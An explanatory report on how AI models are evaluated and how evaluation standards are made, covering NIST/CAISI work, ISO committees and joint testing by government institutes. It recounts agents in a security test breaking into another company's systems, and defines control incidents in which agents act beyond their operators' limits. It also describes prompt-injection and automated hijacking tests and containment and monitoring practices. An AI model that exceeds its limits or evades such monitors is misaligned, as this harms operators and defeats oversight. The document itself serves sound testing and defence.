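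The hospital therefore has to recognise harmful programs. An evaluator could write one that appears to calculate an average but hides a patient's details in the decimal places. Averages over small groups can also expose patients, since an average over one patient reveals that patient's value. If the model is also confidential, it needs a protected place to run, which PySyft alone does not provide.

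NIST wants the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring effects such as workers' productivity. The March 2026 announcement contains plans but no measurements. A useful first result would be a comparison of the same test run with and without the privacy software, showing how much time the software added and whether the scores changed.

### Agreements with the developers

CAISI cannot test a closed model before release unless the developer provides access. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026), a summary of NIST's press release, reports that the newer agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the wider collaboration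 helped the centre "scale our work in the public interest", according to ExecutiveGov.

Under these agreements, developers can supply versions with reduced safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. CAISI used this kind of access for the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, switching off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models but leaving their trained tendency to refuse in place. Customers used versions with both, so the test scores describe what the models could do rather than what an ordinary user would get from them.

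By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but in early December NIST's list of the centre's releases included only about half a dozen assessments of particular models. One was a 2024 pre-release test conducted jointly with UK AISI, and the rest concerned Chinese models. The public therefore knows more about what CAISI found in Z.ai's products than about what it found in the unreleased models of the companies that cooperate with it.

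Some of this secrecy is official policy. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models and to send the results to other parts of government. Yet NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and reports on the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. Either the order did not cover such models or officials made exceptions for them.

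CAISI could publish how many models it tested each year, how many had a serious fault and how many developers fixed the fault before release. There are good reasons to withhold the details of an attack that works on an unreleased model, but less reason to withhold these totals. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements have prevented any harm or mainly let companies say that the government has tested their products.

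### Open tools and hidden questions

Anyone can inspect an open tool, find its mistakes and correct them. Publishing the test questions as well risks contamination, but if they stay hidden, outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them. CAISSI runs both public and private tests, and its programming results show why evaluators want both.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
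| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISSI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated benchmark that the centre had built.

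The two benchmarks measure different skills, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the Chinese models had learned the public test. SWE-bench Verified tests bug fixing, while PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole program in another programming language. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on the first but loses to it by 17 points on the second, so different strengths could account for much of the gap. To isolate the effect of training on the test, an evaluator would need hidden questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

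The security tests provide a clearer case for keeping some test methods unpublished. CAISSI's attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 with the best of 31 published attacks all failed. Against an automated system that kept developing new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. A test that used only published attacks would have missed the difference between GLM-5.2 and the closed models.

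Hidden questions can leak each time someone uses them. CAISSI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, but it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services, so its hidden questions passed through computers it did not control. A contract can forbid the provider from keeping the questions. The methods OpenMined and CAISSI are studying might eventually add a technical safeguard.

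Luck can inflate the top score among many submissions, just as it can among many prompts. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a hidden test with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the top score will be almost 4 points too high on average. The organisers can limit the number of submissions or retest the winner on new questions.

Outsiders can check a hidden test without seeing all of it. If independent chemists examined a random 100 of DualChem's 600 questions under a confidentiality agreement and found no errors in the answers, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of all the answers were wrong. Scale could also publish some questions when it retires them, which would let everyone judge how hard and realistic they were.

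### When to build and when to enable

Inspect and the assessments of Chinese models are the strongest cases for governments building things themselves. In both, a government team made something it needed for its regular work and could start without anyone's permission. UK AISI then released Inspect for free, so others could use it too. NIST's Dioptra was also free, and NIST had more experience with measurement, but CAISI chose Inspect, which suggests that a free tool attracts users only if it suits the systems they are testing.

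NIST, which runs the AI Technology Evaluation, has no model of its own to promote, but the programme is too new to judge by its results. By the summer of 2027, the number of outside datasets and leading models in the programme will be a better guide to its success than the number of tasks NIST has written.

Working with companies gave CAISSI resources it could not easily have obtained alone. Scale brought chemists and experience in writing questions, and developers gave CAISSI access to models before release. CAISSI already has an agreement to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing, so agencies could adopt a good test quickly. But DualChem took 20 months, and it isn't clear that other evaluators can run it. If only Scale and a few agencies can use the benchmark, the partnership has helped Scale more than the field as a whole.

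These few cases have no comparison group. Nobody knows whether CAISSI would have finished a chemistry test sooner alone, or whether Scale would have built one anyway. The cases also differ in difficulty, since running existing tests on a downloaded model is much easier than writing 600 new questions about dangerous chemistry.

CAISSI could make the next joint benchmark easier to judge by setting three conditions before work starts. The partner would deposit the questions with NIST, so that the test would remain available if the partner changed owners or business plans. The partner would also publish the method, the number of participants and the margins of error with the headline figures. Another evaluator, with no stake in the partner, would rerun the test on two or three models. Scale could accept these conditions and still sell its next benchmark. If a company refused them, CAISSI would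 learn something useful before either side had spent much.

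## How a draft becomes an agreed standard

CAISSI can write conditions into its contract with one partner, but they don't bind anyone else. A practice meant for all evaluators usually has to go through a standards organisation, where competing companies and rival governments must agree on the wording. For example, some evaluators might want an international standard requiring anyone who publishes a benchmark score to state how many tries the model had at each task.

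### From a gap to a published standard

The evaluators would first have to show that a gap exists, for example by collecting reports that nobody can compare. They would check that no existing standard or project covers it and write a proposal, preferably with a draft attached. Most general AI standards come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a subcommittee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Evaluators cannot submit a proposal to SC 42 themselves, so in the United States they would take it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the country on SC 42. If INCITS/AI put it forward, the project would go through the following steps.

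| Step | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five countries must promise experts. | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text. | Often a year or more |
| Committee draft | National members send comments and the experts revise the text. | At least 8 weeks for comments |
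| Enquiry draft | National members vote and comment. Two-thirds of the participating members must agree, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | National members vote yes or no, with no further technical changes. | 8 weeks |

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years. The votes and the comment period alone take about 40 weeks, and most of the remaining time goes to writing and settling objections. At the pace Kalkar and colleagues report, roughly one new model every two months, a leading developer would release about 18 models in three years. Committees can shorten the process by skipping the last vote if the enquiry draft passes without technical changes. They can also aim for a Technical Specification, which needs fewer votes and is the route chosen for red teaming.

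Much of the argument is about single words. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A delegate whose company prefers to keep its test settings private might accept that evaluators "should" report the number of tries but oppose "shall". A committee that wants to finish may settle for "should", and the standard would then do little to improve the reports that most need improving.

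A carefully drafted standard can also be published just before the technology changes. SC 42 first met in 2018, and its standard on AI concepts and terms, ISO/IEC 22989, came out in July 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later. According to NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), work on an amendment was already under way by that year, but in March 2026 the amendment on generative AI was still on the list of projects NIST was contributing to.

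### Deciding what is ready

The 2024 plan (NIST AI 100-5) is NIST's main attempt to decide which topics are ready for a standard. NIST considered whether a well-defined need was widely recognised, whether worldwide involvement would improve the standard or its adoption, how much more useful a standard would be if it came soon, and whether there was enough scientific work to build on. NIST judged these qualitatively and acknowledged that the field still needed a rigorous way to assess readiness.

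NIST put testing methods in the top tier, for topics that are urgent and ready for standardization, and test datasets in the second. The third tier holds topics that need much more basic research, such as techniques for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. But NIST did not consider all testing methods ready. It saw a good basis for standards on how to demonstrate validity, which is more optimistic than the record of published benchmarks suggests, but wanted further study of red teaming and of measuring effects on people in realistic settings. ISO and IEC still registered their red-teaming project nine months later, because the members of SC 42 decide which projects to start and NIST can only advise them.

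The ranking has stayed in use through a change of government. The edition by Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025), published three months into President Trump's second term, made only minor editorial changes, and NIST was still using the same tiers in March 2026.

A committee that sets a standard too early can lock in a bad method. NIST warns that a standard that runs ahead of the science "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Suppose a committee had set a maximum answer length for reasoning tests in early 2024 to keep conditions the same for every model. Later that year, developers began releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the limit would have cut that reasoning short. Evaluators whose contracts cited the standard would have had to keep running a test they knew was wrong until the committee agreed on a revision.

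Waiting also makes agreement harder. Each company builds its own test, trains staff to use it and accumulates years of results that it doesn't want to throw away. By the time the science has settled, every company has a reason to want its own method to become the standard.

The balance between these risks depends on the kind of rule. A requirement to report the number of tries needs little science and would do no lasting harm if somebody later found a better way to test. A requirement to use exactly ten tries could do harm, because ten may be the wrong number for next year's models. So it makes sense to standardise definitions and reporting first. NIST similarly argues that standards on how organisations manage risk, such as ISO/IEC 42001, are especially useful while nobody can specify how well a system has to perform.

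### NIST's zero drafts

People who use or write standards repeatedly told NIST that they wanted AI standards quickly and that they wanted a much wider range of people to help write them. These goals are hard to meet together, and in March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to try to do both. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it after more comments and then submits it to a standards organisation. People who would never join a committee can email NIST, and organisations can host listening sessions.

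NIST initially proposed four topics. It chose testing and documentation based on the comments it received, and adjusted both topics to avoid overlap with existing projects. It set aside the other two, which were a map of AI terms and system structures, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content such as deepfakes. All four fell within areas that NIST had placed in its top tier, so it did not choose on readiness alone.

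Civil society groups have used this route. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center asked NIST for clearer advice on documenting whole systems, putting the documentation into practice and managing data. NIST's stated scope for its July 2026 draft on documentation still mentions only models and datasets.

The testing draft is further behind. NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025, and at the end of July 2026 its project page still had only the outline.

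The pilot may therefore not save time overall. Suppose a standard normally takes 36 months, including 12 for the first draft. If NIST's text saves those 12 months but takes 24 to prepare, the standard will appear a year later than if the committee had started at once. By the end of July 2026, NIST had spent more than 16 months on the project without finishing either draft. The stronger argument for zero drafts is that more people can influence the text, but that benefit lasts only if the committee keeps what they contributed. NIST cannot guarantee this, because it expects to have no more influence after submitting the testing draft than a typical contributor to a national delegation.

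### What the testing outline covers

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) outlines a standard that would help organisations plan their tests without prescribing specific ones. The standard starts with the four terms in TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), which people often use interchangeably.

*Evaluation* is the broadest term and means finding out, by a documented method, how far something meets a set of criteria. *Verification* and *validation* are evaluations with particular aims. If the insurance company had ordered its assistant from a supplier, the supplier would verify it by checking that it met the written specification. The insurer would validate it by checking that it did the job customers needed. The assistant could pass verification but fail validation if the specification left something out. *Testing*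 is one method of evaluation, with a strict and repeatable procedure. Interviewing customers is another method.

The standard would then explain how to turn a broad aim into something measurable and how to choose methods that fit the budget. In NIST's example, an organisation wants to know whether its system is secure but examines only the model. Its findings would not describe the security of the system, because it would not have examined the infrastructure around the model.

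NIST also wants the standard to state clearly what tests cannot do. In general, nobody can prove mathematically that a large model will behave as specified. Many test results are probabilities and may go out of date when the model or its surroundings change. Testing may never fully answer some of the most debated questions, including ethical ones.

The draft mostly leaves out specific methods because NIST judged that the field was changing too fast for the standard to prescribe them. NIST plans to catalogue current methods in an appendix, which it expects to be incomplete. The main text mentions red teaming as an example of a term that people in AI use inconsistently. The draft has no rule about the number of tries, but evaluators would have to report what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results were and why they made certain choices.

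Two teams could therefore follow the eventual standard and still report 20 and 89 per cent for the same model, although their explanations should let a reader see why the results differ. A first standard covering every kind of AI system probably can't achieve more than that. The standard will be of limited use unless more specific ones follow, and NIST intends the framework to fit with ISO/IEC's current and future standards on AI testing.

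### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST gets some outside help from a consortium that it announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a stronger focus on innovation and adoption, and invited new members. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement, so the membership may have changed.

The consortium has six task groups. One is working on the testing zero draft. Another is working on templates for documenting datasets, models, whole systems and tests, and these templates may meet part of the Center for Democracy and Technology's request. A third will list the gaps and open questions in evaluation science. A fourth is developing tools for NIST's ARIA programme. The fifth, with the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, looks for ways to reduce faults, such as leaks of sensitive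 information, in language models that intelligence analysts might use. NIST has also restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, foreign organisations may apply to join, but individuals may not join on their own account. Members normally have to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that names every employee who takes part, even informally. In July 2026, NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August.

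Members may describe their role in public only in wording that NIST supplies, and NIST asks them to clear draft opinion pieces with it. These rules prevent companies from using membership as an endorsement of their products, but they could also put off advocacy groups, whose work includes criticising government agencies in public. The testing draft will still need the votes of SC 42's members, whatever the consortium agrees.

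### The international and European committees

SC 42 already has several projects on testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. The committee is extending it to systems that predict numbers, group similar items or make recommendations. Another group is working on metrics for language tasks. The 42119 series, which includes the red-teaming project, comes from a joint group with ISO/IEC's software-testing experts. SC 42 also has a project on schemes for checking whether products and organisations meet AI standards.

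These projects leave much of the field uncovered. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, cites NIST's observation that relatively few SC 42 projects had focused on measurement, and that none dealt with monitoring the effects of deployed AI on society. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's policy and international work on AI standards, similarly said in May that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older systems that make predictions (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026). Most organisations still use such systems, so that work is still useful, but companies are now deploying agents as well.

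The European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the two organisations for standards to support the EU's AI Act, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The request covered ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and dataset quality. The committee missed the deadline, and the first major draft written for the Act, on companies' quality management, did not go out for public comment until October 2025.

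One reason for the delay is that the Commission requested the standards before legislators adopted the Act in 2024, so the experts had to work from a text that was still changing. They also couldn't just copy SC 42's work, because ISO/IEC standards on AI risk are mainly about risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers have long written product standards that prevent electric shocks, but few people had ever tried to write one that protects a job applicant from discrimination. Most of the experts also did this work alongside their regular jobs.

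The legal role of the standards made agreement harder. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so delegates had good reason to fight over details they might have let pass in a purely voluntary text.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry vote could go straight to publication. This saves months but gives people outside the small groups fewer chances to object.

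### Quicker texts from industry and a proposed taskforce

Industry groups can publish much faster because they need only their own members' agreement. The Frontier Model Forum has issued briefs and technical reports on how to evaluate advanced models. Its members build those models, so they know which practices are feasible and can begin using them immediately. They also choose which subjects to cover, and an outsider who thinks a recommendation is too weak cannot vote on it or appeal.

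MLCommons, whose participants include universities and companies, released a trial version of its safety benchmark in April 2024 and the first full version, AILuminate, that December. The benchmark tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, and MLCommons keeps some prompts hidden. An ISO project might have completed its first vote and part of a working draft in those eight months.

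Formal standards can also draw on documents that were written more quickly. MLCommons is contributing to the 42119 series, and committees have cited NIST's risk management framework in formal standards. Publishing the faster document first makes sense because the committee can see how a method worked in practice before making it a standard. But the committee risks hearing mostly from people who already use the method. Before adopting an industry test, it could ask an evaluator who did not help write the test to try it.

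In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues proposed instead that a public EU taskforce set standards for evaluating the general-purpose models behind most chatbots. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC did not cover these models, only high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The taskforce's standards would aim for results that are sound under the test conditions, hold outside them, and can be reproduced by other teams. They would also aim for tests that evaluators can move between models and settings.

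A taskforce could revise its rules as soon as evaluators found a fault, without waiting for dozens of national members to vote. It could also refuse to weaken a rule that developers disliked. But its documents would be guidelines, and countries outside the EU, which would have had no say in them, might write their own. The proposal makes the most sense for rules that need changing every few months. A consensus body could handle the definitions and reporting rules, which can stay the same for longer.

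### Ten practices in three months

Government agencies can move even faster. In July 2026, AI agents in one company's security test broke into another company's systems. Three months later, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for managing such incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test their models.

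NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) follow an incident from preparation to public reporting.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; shut down the activity |
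| Recover | Strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

The detailed advice is that developers should give agents only the access they need and assume that agents will often find and exploit weak spots. Both people and AI systems should red-team the controls before anyone relies on them.

The agencies also define a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. The definition excludes agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions, since the attacker told them what to do. An email assistant that followed a prompt injection could therefore cause a serious security breach that would not count as a control incident. Another organisation might well count it, in which case their incident totals would not be comparable.

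The agencies could work quickly partly because they could build on earlier work. The practices refer throughout to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people had attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, two months before the break-in. This suggests that agencies can write advice on a subject they already know in about three months, but would probably need longer for a new one.

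The practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In its announcement, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt them, but a small firm with one chatbot could reasonably ignore most of the ten.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to score the severity of each incident, but they leave a common scoring scale for future work. Until one exists, two developers may rate the same incident differently. SC 42 has a project on a shared format for AI incident reports, with NIST as editor, so the two efforts could eventually merge. Developers can follow the agencies' guideline now, and the committee would learn from their experience which details a report needs.

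### Who takes part and what it costs

Countries cast the formal votes at ISO, but individual experts write the drafts, usually paid by their employers. An expert who spends five hours a week on one project for three years gives it 780 hours, which costs $78,000 at $100 an hour, before travel. In March NIST listed contributions to 15 international AI projects or series, and spending five hours a week on each would take about two full-time employees.

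Fees add to the cost of taking part. INCITS charges its members every year, although BSI lets experts join its committees for free. Published standards often cost money too. ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, whereas NIST's guidelines are free. These sums are small for a large developer, but a charity may only be able to afford one person to follow one project, and that person will miss whatever a neighbouring group decides.

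The clearest figures on who takes part come from Europe. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and about 9 per cent from civil society. A headcount doesn't measure influence, because national delegations cast the votes and some members say little. But a committee's experts settle most questions before the vote, in comments and meetings, and people who are paid to attend have an advantage there. Even so, a committee of company employees won't necessarily side with AI developers, since a bank that buys AI may want stricter tests than the developer that sells it.

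There are barriers besides money. At the event where Dunietz spoke, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it had historically been difficult to involve a wide range of professionals. According to GovCIO Media, she thought discussions often focused so heavily on technical processes that others could not see how their own work fitted in. A nurse who knows how patients misunderstand a chatbot may have more to offer a standard on user trials than another software engineer, but first has to learn terms such as "committee draft".

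The EU funds a few organisations to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in European standards work. They can comment on drafts but cannot vote. NIST suggests that people who want more influence form coalitions to resist badly founded projects. A coalition would also let several small groups share the cost of one expert. Commenting on a zero draft takes less effort still, because one good comment may take a few days. Neither coalitions nor comments fully replace attending the meetings, where delegates can remove a sentence that a charity got into NIST's draft.

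### Checking whether a standard worked

Standards organisations often treat publication as the goal, according to a report that Lane, an economist, wrote for NIST as a contractor (NIST GCR 26-069). The report does not necessarily reflect the agency's views. Lane found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their aims, and even less on AI standards. In 2024, NIST's advisory committee had recommended that the agency work out how to measure the effects of standards.

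Lane proposes to begin with a *theory of change*, a step-by-step account of how the standard is supposed to make a difference. For the standard on tries, the inputs would be the experts' time and existing research, the activities would be drafting and voting, and the output would be the published text. The first outcome would be that evaluators report the number of tries. The final goal might be that buyers choose better models. If the goal is not met, the account helps find the step that failed. Perhaps nobody adopted the standard, or everyone did and buyers ignored the reported number.

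Adoption is hard to measure. Lane suggests counting purchases, downloads and citations, surveying likely users, and checking whether published documents follow the standard's rules. The last would work best here, since a researcher can read a sample of evaluation reports and see whether each states the number of tries. Downloads would be a poor guide, because a company can download a standard without following it.

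The evaluation also needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Suppose the share of reports that state the number of tries rises from 40 to 90 per cent among organisations that adopt the standard. Among those that do not, the share rises from 40 to 70 per cent because journals have begun to ask for the information. A before-and-after comparison of adopters would attribute the full 50-point rise to the standard. Subtracting the 30-point rise among non-adopters leaves an estimated effect of 20 percentage points.

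This method, called *difference in differences*, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the standard. That may be false, because organisations that volunteer for a standard are often more careful already and might have improved faster anyway. Researchers could check whether the groups were changing by similar amounts in earlier years. They could also compare the new standard with an older or rival one, which is sometimes more realistic than comparing it with no standard.

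Nobody has yet applied Lane's approach to an AI standard, and she presents it as a starting point for discussion. A full evaluation can be expensive, so she recommends a feasibility study first and notes that using existing data can reduce the cost. Ideally, the researchers would be independent of the organisation that wrote the standard and would start collecting data before it took effect. For NIST's testing draft, they could start by sampling a few hundred evaluation reports now, while there is no finished standard to follow.

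## How governments share the work among themselves

While standards committees negotiate, government institutes in several countries are already testing the same models. Suppose a British institute reports that a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and a Korean institute reports 75 per cent. The model may be less safe in Korean, or the institutes may have used different requests, settings or definitions of a refusal. A ministry in a third country deciding whether to buy the model needs to know which explanation is correct.

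### How laboratories check one another

Measurement institutes had the same problem with weights and voltages. In 1999 dozens of them agreed to recognise one another's calibration certificates, provided each took part in regular comparisons and shared its results with the others. A company whose scales are certified in one country should then not need a second certificate elsewhere.

A common way to judge such a comparison is to divide the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

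*E* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²).

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the results, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their 95 per cent margins. A value of *E* above 1 suggests that at least one laboratory has made a mistake or understated its uncertainty. If two institutes test a model on separate samples of similar questions and get 67 and 71 per cent, each with a margin of 4 points, *E* is about 0.7 and the results agree. If the second institute gets 75 per cent instead, *E* is 1.4 and both should look for the cause.

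This works only if the margins include every important source of error. Measurement science has methods for combining random and systematic errors, as *Reality Check* (2025) points out, but the margins in AI reports usually cover only random error. Two institutes that use different prompts could therefore get results that differ by far more than their margins, even if neither has made a mistake.

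### From safety institutes to measurement science

The closest AI equivalent of the measurement institutes' arrangement is the international network NAAIMES. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese developers make many of the models that the members test.

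In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and took the current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "Safety" from their names.

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should set their aims in advance, report enough for others to repeat the work, and decide whether to measure a model's best or typical performance. They should check the quality of their results, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They should also estimate uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures.

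All eight leave the number of tries and the scoring rule to the evaluator, which is probably why ten governments could agree on them. The network's July 2026 guidance is more specific, but it omits red teaming and uplift trials and refers evaluators elsewhere for most questions about agents, which the network plans to cover next.

The members also published five open questions: what to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, whether every evaluation needs a theory of how what it measures could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, and how to test whole systems instead of models. Individual members then wrote answers. France's institute advised evaluators to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. They can then run a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. Singapore answered the question about whole systems, and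 Canada answered the one about disclosure.

### Three joint exercises

The network has published three exercises in which several institutes tested the same models.

| Date | Leaders | Subject | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | School mathematics, reading comprehension, performance in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests |
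| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking | Two unnamed models for each subject |

The first was a trial run. The institutes knew that models already scored close to the maximum on the mathematics and reading benchmarks, but NIST explained that they mainly wanted to learn about the process of joint testing. An easy benchmark can help with that, because an institute that gets an unusually low score probably has a fault in its set-up.

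*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and ways around safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and staff at the institutes marked the answers in languages they knew. On average, 85 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 74 per cent of the other's. Answers were usually slightly less safe in other languages than in English.

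An AI judge marked the same answers and disagreed with the human markers on more than 5 per cent of them in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent. Often the model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge had detected only the warning. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have overestimated safety by different amounts in different languages.

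Some disagreements came from differences in national law rather than from the model. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016 but lasts in Britain until the end of 2035. However good the translation, the same answer could therefore be acceptable in Canada and a failure in Britain.

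Japan and Australia reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing set-ups. This part of the exercise most resembles a comparison between laboratories, because different laboratories ran the same prompts. However, the published scores come from a single run by Singapore in each language.

### What went wrong when they tested agents

The third exercise was harder because the institutes had to translate the agents' tools as well as their tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agents behaved safely in an average of about 46 and 23 per cent of the fraud and data-leak tasks. AI judges disagreed with human markers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human markers counted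 this as a failure, but some AI judges counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

A pass also meant different things in different tasks. Refusal counted as a pass on a malicious task but a failure on an innocent one. If 70 per cent of the tasks were malicious, an agent that refused everything would score 70 per cent despite being useless. The French team therefore recommended a separate pass rate for each kind of task.

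Canada's team found that both agents seemed to resist an attacker's hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that the agents were probably worse at following Farsi instructions and using the translated tools. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A government that saw only the pass rates might have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

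Even the shared figures did not always match. The Canadian chapter puts one agent's pass rate in English at 57.1 per cent, while the French chapter puts it at 60 per cent.

For the hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran two benchmarks with the same settings, allowing ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and ten attempts gave hardly more certainty about the average success rate than five. In the detailed results, making the output more random hurt Model E but not Model F, although the summary lists Model F as the one affected.

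The scoring rule mattered more. On one benchmark, one model solved 49 per cent of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 57 per cent, so counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded would have raised both scores sharply.

The institutes also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. The faults did not cause all of those failures, because the search was crude and the agents could sometimes work around the faults.

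The advice about settings goes out of date faster than the advice about checking for faults. Both models were weak by current standards and often wasted their tokens. NAAIMES now cites UK AISI work in which larger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks.

### British and American joint tests

The British and American institutes also test models together outside the network. In late 2024 they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release and before its parameters were due to become public.

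CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. The institutes also used a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

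Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models completed it in six and seven. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The network also had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected systems.

Working together probably saved time, since CAISSI took 31 days to assess GLM-5.2, though that assessment covered many more subjects. But a joint report is weaker confirmation than two separate ones, because readers cannot see whether the institutes would have reached the same result independently. For GLM-5.2, the British institute used its own tasks and still got similar results. A quick joint test followed by separate ones would provide both early results and independent confirmation.

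### Who designs a test and who runs it

The joint exercises gave some members much more control than others. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority in their November 2026 study. *Design authority* is the power to decide what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. *Infrastructure authority* is control of the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs.

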